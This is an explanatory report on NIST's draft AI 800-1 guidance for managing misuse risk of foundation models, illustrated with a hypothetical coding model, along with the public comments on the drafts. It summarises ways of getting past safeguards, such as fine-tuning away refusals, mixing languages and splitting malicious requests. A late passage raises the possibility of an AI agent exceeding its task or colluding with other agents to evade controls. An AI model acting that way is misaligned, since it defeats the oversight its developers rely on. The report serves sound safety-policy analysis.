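Besides testing the model, the company needs to estimate the harm from misuse. For a common kind of cyberattack, Appendix E recommends starting with the harm that such attacks already cause and then estimating how much the model would change it. This avoids having to predict thousands of separate attacks.

For ransomware attacks on hospitals, the baseline would include direct losses, income lost while systems are down, and the cost of defences. Some harms, such as the exposure of patients' records, are hard to express in money. The company might value such harms by what organizations pay to prevent them, or describe them in other units. Where the data are poor, it could combine estimates from independent experts.

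The U.S. AI Safety Institute then gives an example. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that used to take 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can carry out more attacks in the same period:

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The estimated risk is 1.25 times the baseline, so the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline. The increase is 25% rather than 20% because the attacker uses the saved time for more attacks, each of which also takes less time. If the automated share were 50%, the number of attacks would double, and at 80% it would be five times as high.

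The only condition the institute states is perfect efficiency, which in the example means that the attacker spends no time on the model's share of the work. If the attacker had to spend 5 of the 20 saved hours checking that work, each attack would take 85 hours and the increase would be about 18%. The calculation also assumes that attackers use all their spare time for more attacks, and that the extra attacks succeed as often and do as much damage as the earlier ones.

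The 20% example covers only automation. For the coding model, the table, whose figures are all invented, adds attainment (more attempts succeed) and accessibility (more people attack).

| Quantity | Without the coding model | With the coding model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack hospitals | 40 | 44 | Accessibility, × 1.1 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 10 | 12.5 | Automation, × 1.25 |
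| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 6% | Attainment, × 1.2 |
| Harm per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| Expected harm each year | $100 million | $165 million | × 1.65 |

The added risk is $65 million a year, or 0.65 times the baseline. Separately, the three effects would add $10 million, $25 million and $20 million, or $55 million in total. The other $10 million arises because the effects multiply one another when there are more gangs, each gang makes more attempts, and a larger share of those attempts succeeds.

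The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this regular, because the quantities influence one another. A gang probably attacks the easiest hospitals first, so its extra attempts may fail more often, and harm may grow more slowly than the number of attacks. Harm could also grow faster, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals or make small clinics profitable to attack. A company that counts these new criminals under automation must not count them again under accessibility. The institute asks developers to work out whether such effects make the estimate too high or too low and correct for them, or to use a method that includes them from the start.

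For rare and very costly events, the appendix recommends that the company instead multiply the harm by the increase in its likelihood. Several of the most expensive cyberattacks in history were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without help. In another invented example, a worm would cause $10 billion in damage and the coding model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.5%, so the added risk is $50 million a year.

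### Where the method is weakest

Most tests do not produce the numbers this calculation requires. A benchmark might show that the coding model solves 40% of a set of puzzles, but the company needs to know how many hours the model would save a gang or how many more of the gang's attacks would succeed. A careful uplift study could measure some of this. Otherwise the company has to make an informed guess. The 20% in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example is an assumption, and the institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best way to model the risk.

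Uncertain baselines are a second problem, because the calculation multiplies the estimated increase by the baseline. If the available data put the yearly harm from ransomware in hospitals anywhere between $50 million and $200 million, the same 65% increase could mean between $32.5 million and $130 million in added harm. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the institute notes that there have been few chemical and biological attacks, which makes their baseline harder to estimate, and that some new abilities in biological design have no baseline.

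The method often relies on expert judgment where data are missing. Experts may estimate the baseline, judge the likelihood of a rare event, grade a model's answers and decide whether a puzzle resembles a real attack. Small differences of opinion can have large effects. In the invented ransomware example, suppose one expert thinks the success rate would stay at 5% with the coding model and another thinks it would rise to 8%. With the other figures unchanged, the added risk would be $37.5 million by the first estimate and $120 million by the second. The institute recommends several independent opinions, and for chemical and biological risks it suggests structured methods that record where experts disagree. These steps would not show which expert was right, and experts who have read the same few studies may all make the same mistake.

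The hardest step is estimating real-world risk from test results. After a release, attackers and security researchers will build new tools around the model and apply it to tasks that nobody tested. Evaluators cannot reproduce all this work in a few weeks. Appendix E states that "better methods for estimating the size of this effect are still needed". Evidence from models already in use is probably the best check, and the institute returns to it throughout the guidance. That evidence takes time to collect and is incomplete because criminals hide what they do. If the coding company underestimated the risk but offered only the API, it could still tighten access. If it had published the weights, it would learn of the error too late to do so.

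## Safeguards, release decisions and disclosure in the misuse guidance

Under Objective 5 of AI 800-1, the hypothetical company uses its test results to decide who may use the coding model and in what form. Objective 6 covers what the company does about misuse after release, and Objective 7 covers what it tells other people.

### Deciding whether to release

Practice 5.1 calls for developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. The evidence can come from red-teaming and from how well similar safeguards have worked on proxy models. If criminals routinely got past the refusal training of a comparable model, the coding company should expect them to get past its own.

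Under Practice 5.2, the company assesses the residual risk of each planned release, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It assesses releases separately because they differ in how many people get access and how much they get. In the invented ransomware figures, the coding model added $65 million a year in expected harm when nothing stopped gangs from using it. Suppose the API's safeguards stop four-fifths of those gangs from using the model, including the ones that would not attack without it. The residual risk of an API release is then $13 million a year. If every gang could strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, the residual risk of publishing the weights would be the full $65 million.

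If the remaining risk is too high, Practice 5.3 calls for the company to consider changing or delaying the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to improve its risk estimate or admit fewer users. After adding safeguards, it should consider red-teaming the model again. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests looking for ways to release a model that produce real-world evidence without much risk. For the coding model, this might mean a trial with a few hundred known customers. The institute's July 2024 draft had also listed cancelling the release as an option.

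The company can also leave a margin of safety. The institute's 2025 glossary defines this as a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the actual risk. The 2024 draft placed the buffer between the estimated risk and the developer's risk tolerance. The older definition is easier to apply, because a company knows its tolerance but cannot observe the actual risk in advance. The company can meet both definitions by raising its risk estimate and checking whether the higher figure is still tolerable.

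The buffer is necessary because people keep finding ways to improve a model and get around its safeguards after release. The institute recommends a larger buffer for risks that are more severe or less certain. The true figure may be far above an uncertain estimate, and the same error does more damage when the harm is severe. Underestimating a destructive worm by half, for example, could cost billions of dollars before anyone corrects the mistake, whereas the same error about spam would be a nuisance.

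Suppose the coding company will tolerate $30 million a year in added harm. If it doubles its $13 million estimate to allow for error, it gets $26 million and can open the API, but if it triples the estimate, it gets $39 million and has to wait. The institute gives no rule for choosing between these multipliers.

The institute also does not set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk. In 2024 it asked each developer to define its own threshold for every threat profile. The 2025 draft refers more loosely to the organization's risk tolerances and suggests recording why a release falls within them. An outsider with that record could check whether the organization stayed within its own tolerances, but AI 800-1 provides no figure for judging whether those tolerances were too lax.

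### The measures in Appendix B

In Appendix B, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists six kinds of measures against misuse. It warns that their effectiveness can vary widely, and that some cost money or reduce transparency, researchers' access or users' privacy.

**Changes to training.** A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, such as certain biological sequences or known images of child sexual abuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and use methods that make the refusals harder to remove. It can try machine unlearning, which aims to reduce a trained model's knowledge of a harmful subject. Appendix D describes the limits of filtering data in biology. A model may be good at tasks it never saw in training because its skills carry over from related ones, and someone who steals the weights can train the model on the missing data. Filtering can also hinder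 legitimate researchers. Filtering would probably work even less well for the coding model, since the examples that teach a model to repair flaws also teach it to recognize them.

A company can use classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into categories, to look for signs of misuse, and have people review some of the results. It can then block a request, change the answer or restrict the user. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests often look the same. In Appendix E's examples, an attacker presents a phishing email as ordinary outreach, pretends to be a developer fixing their own code, or asks separately for pieces of code that are malicious only in combination. The institute accepts that a company may be unable to stop all such requests without also blocking legitimate work.

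A company can reserve the riskiest features for users it trusts more. For chemistry and biology, Appendix D suggests basic identity checks for abilities with many legitimate uses, proof of institutional affiliation for abilities that could also do serious harm, and very tight restrictions for abilities with almost no legitimate use. The company should also consider whether to let customers fine-tune the model through the API, because they could train it to refuse less often. The institute cites Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when users do not intend it to.

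A company can stage a release by offering an API before it publishes weights, or by starting with a small group and expanding. The institute warns against expecting too much from the head start that early access gives security teams, because organizations are slow to adopt defensive tools and install patches. Many old systems can no longer receive patches, so a hospital that depends on one would remain exposed even after a security team found the flaw.

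AI developers can work with outside defenders, for example by helping security specialists repair weak infrastructure or helping companies that make synthetic DNA screen suspicious orders. These protections also work against attackers who use another developer's model.

**Delaying development.** The heading for this measure in Appendix B refers to stopping development of a model that presents significant misuse risk. The text below it suggests only that, if other practical safeguards are insufficient, it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly and, if necessary, delay the model.

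Appendix B contains no success rates for these measures. The institute usually cites one or two papers or reports for each suggestion, and some of these are about weaknesses or ways of testing, such as the work on fine-tuning and a comparison of methods for checking whether unlearning has lasted. In its list of challenges, the institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and cites attacks, including one that mixes languages. Appendix B is therefore a list of things to try, and evidence that a measure works on the coding model would have to come largely from the company's own tests.

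### Monitoring and responding to misuse

Objective 6 begins with the company monitoring its API and other distribution channels for misuse while protecting users' privacy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests doing this in tiers, with automated scans first and human review of the cases they flag, so that employees read fewer private conversations. The company should periodically have a red team try to avoid detection, because a monitoring system that reports no misuse may be missing it.

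Usage over a longer period can reveal more than a single request. One question about a flaw in hospital software is ambiguous, but an account that asks about the same flaw in dozens of hospitals' systems deserves attention. Even then, the customer may be a security researcher. Appendix E also recommends following forums, news reports and security advisories for signs that attackers are using the model or a similar one.

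Under Practice 6.2, the company decides in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse, how it would strengthen its safeguards against a new kind of misuse, and how an incident would affect later releases. For serious risks, it should consider practice drills. This advice is general, and NIST has since planned more detailed work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering adding a section on misuse and malfunction to SP 800-61, its main incident-response guide. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes separate practices from October 2026 for incidents that AI agents cause without instructions from anyone.

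Three other practices make it easier for people to report problems. Under one of them, Practice 6.3, the company protects and rewards people who report misuse or weaknesses that could lead to it, and sets up a formal process for handling concerns from the public, employees and contractors. An engineer who thinks the launch tests were inadequate could then raise the concern with someone other than the manager who approved them.

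Practice 6.4 concerns safe harbours, which are promises not to punish outside researchers for testing a model. Someone who tries to make the coding model write ransomware may break its terms of service even if they intend to report the weakness. The company should publish a policy on how to disclose flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow it and act in good faith, or restrict their accounts. It can also give vetted researchers access to a version with fewer safeguards. The promise covers only the company's own actions, so it could not protect a researcher from a prosecutor or from a hospital whose systems the researcher had damaged.

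Under Practice 6.5, the company pays bounties for flaws that researchers report under the disclosure policy. The institute suggests learning from similar programmes that software companies already run. The bounties give researchers a reason to tell the company about a weakness before publishing it.

### Disclosing how the company manages risk

Objective 7 calls for regular transparency reports, for example with each major version of a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests including:

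- the methods and results of tests before and after release;
- the safeguards on each distribution channel;
- relevant information about the training data, such as how the company filtered it;
- the company's process for assessing risk and deciding on releases;
- steps that businesses building on the model should take.

Publishing too much detail could help attackers. If the coding company published the exact rules its filter uses, a gang could write requests that avoid them. The company could instead report how often red teams got past the filter and how many hours they spent trying. For chemical and biological risks, Appendix D distinguishes information that may be useful to publish, such as general methods and broad categories of attacker, from information that may be suitable only for a limited group, such as detailed attack scenarios and estimates of their risk.

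Under Practice 7.2, the company should give other developers and businesses that use the model at least as much detail as the suggested records for each practice contain, where appropriate. Under Practice 7.3, the company defines which incidents it will report, puts verified reports in a standard format, and sends them to other developers and public incident databases. If criminals found a way to make the coding model write ransomware, a quick report could help a rival fix the same weakness. But because the company chooses which incidents count, a low number of reports could reflect a narrow definition.

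### Roles for other organizations

Initial developers do not control everything that happens to a model, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute gives smaller roles to other organizations:

- Cloud providers can protect the weights and other sensitive material that developers keep on their computers, and agree with developers on security that matches the risk.
- Platforms that host models for download can write terms of service against misuse, watch for violations and report them.
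- Businesses that adapt a model or build it into an application inherit some of its risks. They can start from the developer's information and then assess their own safeguards and intended use.
- Outside evaluators can review developers' records, help set standards for audits, and improve the use of evidence about harm in the real world.

App stores, academic researchers, government agencies and the public also have roles. For example, app stores can set terms and apply their own safeguards, and government agencies can study sensitive threats in classified settings and prosecute criminals.

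This arrangement depends on organizations sharing information. Suppose a business adds the coding model to a tool for hospital technicians and gives it access to live networks. The initial developer may never have tested that use, and the business may not know which safeguards failed in earlier tests. Each has information the other needs, but AI 800-1 does not require either to share it.

### Two release decisions for the coding model

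The company first considers the API and then the weights. The table applies the draft's measures to both.

| Measure | After an API release | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The company can improve it when someone gets around it | Users can remove it with further training |
| Filters on requests and answers | The company runs and updates them | Users can run the model without them |
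| Accounts and monitoring | The company can spot suspicious patterns and close accounts | The company cannot see private use and relies on public reports and hosting platforms |
| Withdrawal | The company can restore an older version or shut off access | The company can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies |
| Head start for defenders | The company can expand access gradually | Possible only before publication |
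| Bounties and outside reports | A repair can reach every user | A repair can go into a new version, but old copies keep the flaw |

For the API, the company might start with verified customers, watch for misuse and expand access if its $13 million estimate proves accurate. If the estimate is too low, the company can tighten access, although it cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

Publishing the weights requires a stronger case because the company has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. The estimated $65 million in added harm is more than twice the company's $30 million tolerance, so under its own rule it should not publish yet. The decision could be different if another developer had already published an equally capable model, because the marginal risk would then be much smaller. NIST says it revised the second draft to support the guidance's "proportional application"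 to developers of open models, and under that approach a low marginal risk would justify fewer precautions.

Experience with the API would help the company decide whether to publish the weights, but it could also mislead. The filters that stop gangs from using the model also prevent the company from seeing what those gangs could do with an unfiltered copy. A year with little misuse through the API is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, and the company should rely more on tests in which skilled attackers use the model without its safeguards.

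## What commenters said and what NIST changed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for public comments on AI 800-1 twice, from 26 July to 9 September 2024 and from 15 January to 15 March 2025. Most of the second round took place after President Trump had revoked the order behind the guidance. NIST said more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded to the first round. That may be a count of people rather than submissions, since several experts can sign one. The second round had a public docket, NIST-2025-0001 (Federal Register, 2025), but no total for that round has been found.

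No letter from an individual AI laboratory has been found either. The nearest equivalent is a first-round submission from the Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit that drew on its member firms' experience of safety work. SIIA wrote for nearly 400 software and information companies. The academics included four researchers at Princeton CITP (2024), the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, among them Sayash Kapoor, whose paper on open models the institute had cited in its first draft. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, also commented on that draft. Other responses include Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Request for Comment* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*. Think tanks and advocacy groups concerned with AI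 safety, civil liberties and biosecurity commented in both rounds.

Most of these organizations welcomed the guidance but disagreed about how it should work. The table sorts the main first-round requests by outcome. NIST announced its changes by theme and did not answer individual letters, so a new passage that matches a request may have been added for other reasons.

| Request in the first round | Outcome in the second draft |
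|---|---|
| Refer explicitly to marginal risk | Adopted |
| Advise organizations other than the initial developer | Adopted, though developers remain the main readers |
| Show when each practice applies | Adopted in part, with a diagram of the AI lifecycle and more detail on timing |
| Suit the guidance to open models | Adopted in part, without separate practices for them |
| Allow for weak measurement science | Adopted in part, as general warnings |
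| Warn about the dangers of disclosure | Adopted in part |
| Cover AI agents | Adopted in part, through tests of models that work alone |
| Define the difference between a model and a system | Not adopted, though the tests cover both |
| Cover specialized biological models | Not adopted |
| Cover models that act against their developers' intentions | Not adopted |

### Whether to judge a model against existing tools

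In the first draft, the institute asked developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor". The Frontier Model Forum asked whether this meant marginal risk, a term the draft did not use for it. The group argued that a test should show what a model adds to an online search, since a search engine can also find dangerous information. It considered this comparison appropriate for major threats to public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons, but preferred an absolute measure for some other harms. For example, whether a system discriminates matters more than whether an older system was worse.

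Princeton CITP wanted marginal risk to guide the release decision itself. Its researchers pointed out that attackers can get better results from an existing model by running it many more times on the same problem or connecting it to a program that checks its code. If an older model with such help can already do what the coding model does, the hypothetical company would prevent little harm by withholding the coding model. The researchers suggested that in such cases developers consider alternatives to delay, such as helping defenders of likely targets.

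The researchers advise updating the comparison as more capable models become openly available, which brings back the problem of the moving baseline. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds $10 million a year in expected harm to what the earlier models made possible. Every developer stays within a tolerance of $30 million a year, but together they add $100 million a year.

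The institute agreed with the commenters and added marginal risk to the second draft's statement of scope. It did less in response to the request about release decisions. Objective 5 does not use the term "marginal risk", so a developer has to infer from the statement of scope that a low marginal risk counts in favour of release. The institute did take up the suggestion about defenders, and the second draft has a new entry in Appendix B on working with outside defenders.

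### Whether the first draft suited open-weight models

Under Objective 5 of the first draft, developers were to increase access to a model, for example by publishing its weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". SIIA argued that this would be extremely difficult for any developer and might be impossible for open developers, who have less control over how people use their models. It also predicted that people would take "managed" to mean that no possibility of harm remained. NIST had not asked for that, since it let each organization set its own risk tolerance, but a court or regulator might read the sentence more strictly.

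SIIA also objected to simply dividing models into open and closed. A developer can offer a model on its own website, sell access through an API, let customers fine-tune it, or publish its weights, training data or code with various restrictions. Each choice creates different risks and permits different precautions. The association feared that uniform rules would sacrifice the benefits that open models bring to competition, research, government use and public safety. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), likewise asked for guidance that recognized the challenges and opportunities of each kind of model.

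The lack of control also supports the opposite conclusion, because a developer that cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use has more reason to gather evidence before release.

The institute softened the text but did not create a separate set of practices for open models. It removed the word "only" from Objective 5, which now begins "Make deployment decisions based on available safeguards and their efficacy". It also changed an entry in Appendix B from ensuring an appropriate level of access to weights to releasing a model in stages. In the second draft, the institute also acknowledged that a developer's size and resources may affect how the developer carries out the practices.

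Developers that publish model weights can now find advice in Appendix B on keeping a channel for reports of misuse and on working with hosting platforms against copies that people have adapted to cause harm. But the institute removed a recommendation from Practice 6.1 that developers consider other ways of spotting patterns of malicious behaviour when attackers run a model privately. Developers of open models therefore have one fewer recommendation to follow, but also less advice on detecting private misuse, which is their hardest monitoring problem.

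The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but the group did not list them. SIIA had asked for practices that also took account of a model's architecture, training method and computing needs, but the second draft does not divide models by these characteristics.

### Whether developers can foresee and measure misuse

SIIA argued that the first draft asked for things nobody yet knew how to do, because there were no formal standards for meeting the objectives and methods for measuring misuse were at an early stage. A company that cannot measure a risk also has trouble deciding how much of it to accept. The association therefore wanted NIST to provide technical guidance for each practice and to label any practice without it "aspirational".

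The Frontier Model Forum agreed that the science was immature but concluded only that NIST should keep revising its advice as knowledge improved. It also asked whom developers should consult about threats. For biology, it recommended people with formal training and laboratory experience, such as microbiologists and virologists, because they can judge whether a plan would work in practice. The Center for Data Innovation proposed treating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, differently from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots.

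Princeton CITP was more concerned that developers would test the wrong thing. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, poses a different risk from a model that writes about hacking. An agent might find a flaw, adapt when a defence blocks it and carry out the rest of an attack without further instructions. CITP wanted developers to test agents in cybersecurity, influence operations and autonomous weapons, and to publish test environments in which outsiders could compare models.

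The best reply to SIIA is that a developer who releases a model without measuring its risk is still making a judgement about that risk. In the second round, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asked for more measurement, especially of safeguards, and suggested adding groups to an uplift study. The coding company, for instance, could give one group of beginners no model, a second group the protected model and a third group a version without safeguards. If the third group broke into the test network far more often than the second, the safeguards would be blocking much of the model's help. If those two groups did equally well, the company would know not to rely on the safeguards.

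The institute's response was mixed. It changed its definition of every objective from "an aspirational outcome" in 2024 to "a target outcome" in 2025, moving away from SIIA's preferred word. But it also acknowledged in a footnote that current science may put some objectives partly out of reach, and it added a recommendation to allow for immature methods when interpreting results. It did not label individual practices.

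NIST also reorganized the first objective. The 2024 draft began with threat profiles and ended with a forecast of the model's abilities. The forecast now comes first, so the profiles can draw on it. This change fits a request in IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* to organize the guidance around a product's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that places them along the AI lifecycle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) then objected that the diagram's stages were too broad and overlapped too much to show a developer when to act, and proposed seven stages, from data collection to maintenance.

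The advice on evaluation changed most. In 2024, NIST told testers to try systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task, but in 2025 it told them to maximize performance. It also now advises developers to test a model during training, after training and inside a product. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was among those asking for more guidance on evaluation, according to Pulse Augur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*.

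That last step partly meets the Frontier Model Forum's request for a clearer distinction between models and systems, though the glossary still doesn't define a system. A product might automatically add text to each user's request to reinforce the model's safeguards, so testing the model alone would miss part of the protection. Under the revised Practice 4.2, a red team can attack the model with and without safeguards, as well as the finished product.

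The first draft mentioned cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons only briefly, mainly as examples, and had no appendix on either. In the second draft, Appendix D alone is 16 pages long, slightly longer than the first draft's entire section on objectives and practices. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the appendix and focused on improving it. AI agents received less attention. Appendix C includes tests in which a model works alone, but the institute did not add agents to its list of challenges or address the Center for Data Innovation's concern that misuse could spread through a network of agents.

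### Who in the supply chain is responsible

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft had only a short paragraph on organizations other than the initial developer. SIIA called this unrealistic, partly because much of the evidence for Objective 6 comes from businesses the developer does not control. It also pointed out that NIST had considered the whole AI lifecycle in its Generative AI Profile.

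Princeton CITP added that defences often work best where an attack arrives. Disinformation has to reach people through a social media platform, for instance, and an attack on software has to exploit a flaw in its code. A developer could give early access to the people who maintain critical software, and let social media companies use a private tool that recognizes its model's watermarked text. The researchers acknowledged that skilled attackers could avoid detection by using open-weight models, but expected the tool to catch people with fewer resources.

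There is still a good case for focusing on the developer first, because when responsibility is spread over many organizations, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. A business that uses the coding model to build a tool for hospitals might rely on the developer's safeguards, while the developer assumes the business has added its own.

The institute kept developers as the main audience and added a section on eight other groups, from cloud providers to the public. It also stated that developers may share responsibility with organizations further down the supply chain. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that had asked for this in the first round of comments, called the second draft a marked improvement. It wanted platforms that host models to go further by setting norms for how developers document the way they manage misuse, as the hosting platform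 Hugging Face had done for other model documentation.

The Institute for Security and Technology doubted that existing ideas of responsibility would work for AI agents. When several agents respond to one another's decisions, the outcome may bear little relation to what the company that set them up intended. The second draft assigns roles to organizations but has no rule for deciding which one is responsible for such an outcome. Developers and their customers would have to settle that through contracts or leave it to the courts.

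### How much to disclose

The industry groups feared that transparency would help attackers. SIIA warned that detailed descriptions of misuse risks and safeguards could guide malicious behaviour. It also expected companies to hesitate to publish material that someone could use against them in court. The institute already told developers to withhold details that would endanger the public or defeat a safeguard, but SIIA considered those exceptions too vague.

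The Frontier Model Forum accepted that outside experts need information to check and repeat a test. But later models may train on published questions, so the Forum suggested publishing some and keeping the rest secret. Outsiders could then examine the method, and the developer could compare scores on the two sets. If a model did much better on the published questions, it had probably seen them in training.

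Other commenters worried that companies would publish documents nobody could use. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the institute to explain the purpose of each suggested record, because an internal log and a report for customers need different formats. It also recommended consulting the intended readers. A hospital that buys a product built on the coding model, for example, may want to know which settings are unsafe, and a general statement about responsible development would not help. The Center for AI Policy, which advocated government action on AI risk, asked in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) which records developers should share beyond their public transparency reports. It had raised a similar question in 2024.

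The second draft gives companies more discretion. In 2024, the institute presented the suggested records as material a developer could share with the public or selected parties, and in 2025 it added that they were useful for internal record-keeping. Practice 7.2 had called for recipients who were independent of the developer and free to publicize deficiencies. The second draft instead has the developer share information with other organizations "as appropriate, to advance the science of AI safety". Accountability remains a stated aim of Objective 7, but no one is responsible for enforcing it.

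NIST also reduced the detail it asks for in red-team records. In the first draft it suggested documenting the strategies a team used, but in the second it asks for a high-level summary of results and the team's feedback. This reduces the risk of publishing instructions for an attack, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the team tried hard enough.

Although the institute pulled back on some disclosure, it added results from post-release tests to the transparency reports and suggested sharing information about threat profiles with other organizations and the public. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for a way to report misuse after release. The first draft already recommended sending reports to incident databases, and the second widened Practice 6.3 so that developers also handle concerns from the public.

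### Whether the guidance should be firmer

In the first round, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the risk thresholds, the protection for people who report problems and the safe harbours for researchers. NIST then dropped the thresholds as a separate practice. It weakened several other passages, as the table shows, but strengthened those in the last two rows.

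| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile | Consider risk in light of the organization's tolerances |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence among other qualities |
| Evidence for safeguards | Establish reliable evidence | Establish evidence |
| A model that existing safeguards cannot protect | Change the plan significantly or do not develop the model | Change the plan significantly and, if necessary, delay development |
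| Performance in tests | Use reasonably optimized systems | Maximize performance |
| Concerns about misuse | Have a process for employees and contractors | Include the public as well |

In its second comment, the Center for AI Policy asked the institute to recommend that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company can choose a limit to fit its results. If the coding company sets its limit at $30 million and then estimates the added harm from publishing the weights at $65 million, it has to delay the release or explain why it changed its mind. If it measures first, it can set the limit at $70 million and record that the release falls within its tolerance.

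SIIA argued against firmer wording because lawmakers had begun to refer to NIST's guidance in legislation, including Colorado's AI law, which could make NIST's voluntary recommendations compulsory. A company might then face penalties for failing to take a measurement that nobody knows how to take. This is a good reason to mark uncertain practices clearly. It is a less persuasive objection to the Center for AI Policy's request, since a company can write down its limit in advance even if its later measurements are poor.

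In the first round, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) went further and asked for consistent, enforceable standards rather than purely voluntary guidelines, according to an online summary of its comments. NIST could not have met that request by changing the draft, because it does not regulate AI companies.

The Institute for Security and Technology thought companies had commercial reasons to follow voluntary advice. Good practices could reduce lawsuits, attract staff and investors, and help a company win government contracts. The institute cited a report by the consultancy Bain, which found that organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI gained twice as much profit from their AI work as those without one. That doesn't show that the practices caused the gain, because a well-run company may be better at both responsible AI and making a profit. The incentive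 also wouldn't be strong for a developer whose model mainly endangers people who are not its customers.

The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the institute to restore some of the guidance it had weakened. The center accepted that employees may have to handle secret information, but said they also have an interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. It therefore wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and join red teams, with protections for confidential material. It said these experts should include social scientists, who can study how criminals behave and how abusive images circulate.

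NIST could use firmer language about tests with dangerous biological agents without burdening developers much. Appendix D says that organizations "typically find it valuable" to test safe substitutes instead of making the dangerous agents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to recommend plainly against the dangerous tests when they involve agents that can spread between people. An accident could harm the public, and the written procedures could help someone who stole them. In the first round of comments, the center had warned that developers might feel pressure to run such experiments to confirm a red team's findings.

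### Requests without an answer

NIST's page on the update still shows the second draft, and no final version responding to the second round of comments appears to have been published. The requests from early 2025, including some that commenters had already made in 2024, therefore remain open. The 2025 policy change, discussed later, explains much of the delay.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeated its request to cover biological AI models, which analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions. It argued that the largest of them meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and are the most likely to help someone design a new pathogen. The institute had written mainly about language models and could reply that practices such as refusal training don't transfer easily to biological ones. The center acknowledged that some advice would not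 fit. NIST had separately asked for information about chemical and biological models in October 2024. The center wanted AI 800-1 to refer to the resulting guidance and to mark which practices apply to biological models.

The center also saw a risk in combining the two kinds of model. Specialized biological tools are hard for beginners to use, so a chatbot's help in operating them could matter more than its knowledge of biology. The second draft mentions such tools briefly, and the center wanted tests devoted to them. EBRC, another scientific group, supported the draft in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (2025) and asked for further study of specialized chemical and biological design tools.

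The institute told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse, but how they should do this is still an open question. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the institute to recommend specific kinds of technique, and favoured those that show a developer only anonymous, aggregated information about what users ask. Such a technique could show that requests about hospital software are increasing, but the coding company would probably still have to examine individual accounts before it could close the ones behind an attack.

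The Center for AI Policy asked for reports to cover security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. Under the current wording of Practice 7.3, the coding company could discover that someone had copied its weights and have nothing to report until that person used them. The group also wanted examples of release options with different levels of access, and a commitment from companies not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith. The draft already recommends protecting people who report problems, so the commitment would mainly make that recommendation more specific.

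In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the draft's focus on misuse but called for later work on accidents and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy made a similar request in both rounds of comments. The second draft is, if anything, further from the subject, since its introduction no longer lists "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people can misuse models.

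The Institute for Security and Technology suggested covering part of this danger under Practice 3.1 by adding the model itself to the insider threats that developers consider. It reasoned that an agent with legitimate access to a company's systems might exceed its task or work with other agents to avoid controls. It described research on the problem as underdeveloped and suggested that the monitoring in Objective 6 might be the best place to address it.

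## How NIST classifies attacks on machine learning

NIST AI 100-2 covers attacks on AI systems, including small systems such as spam filters that aren't dual-use, while AI 800-1 covers the use of capable models to harm others. The two subjects overlap when someone gets past a model's safeguards, which is both an attack on the model and a step towards misuse.

NIST published the current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It excludes unintentional failures and ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model. For example, it covers an email worded to deceive a spam filter, but not a stolen password for the filter's server.

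NIST's classification is mainly meant to give people a common vocabulary. One online archive gained more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and machine-learning researchers and security specialists do not always use the same terms. Vassilev and colleagues describe the most widely studied attacks and do not try to list every one.

### System, stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge

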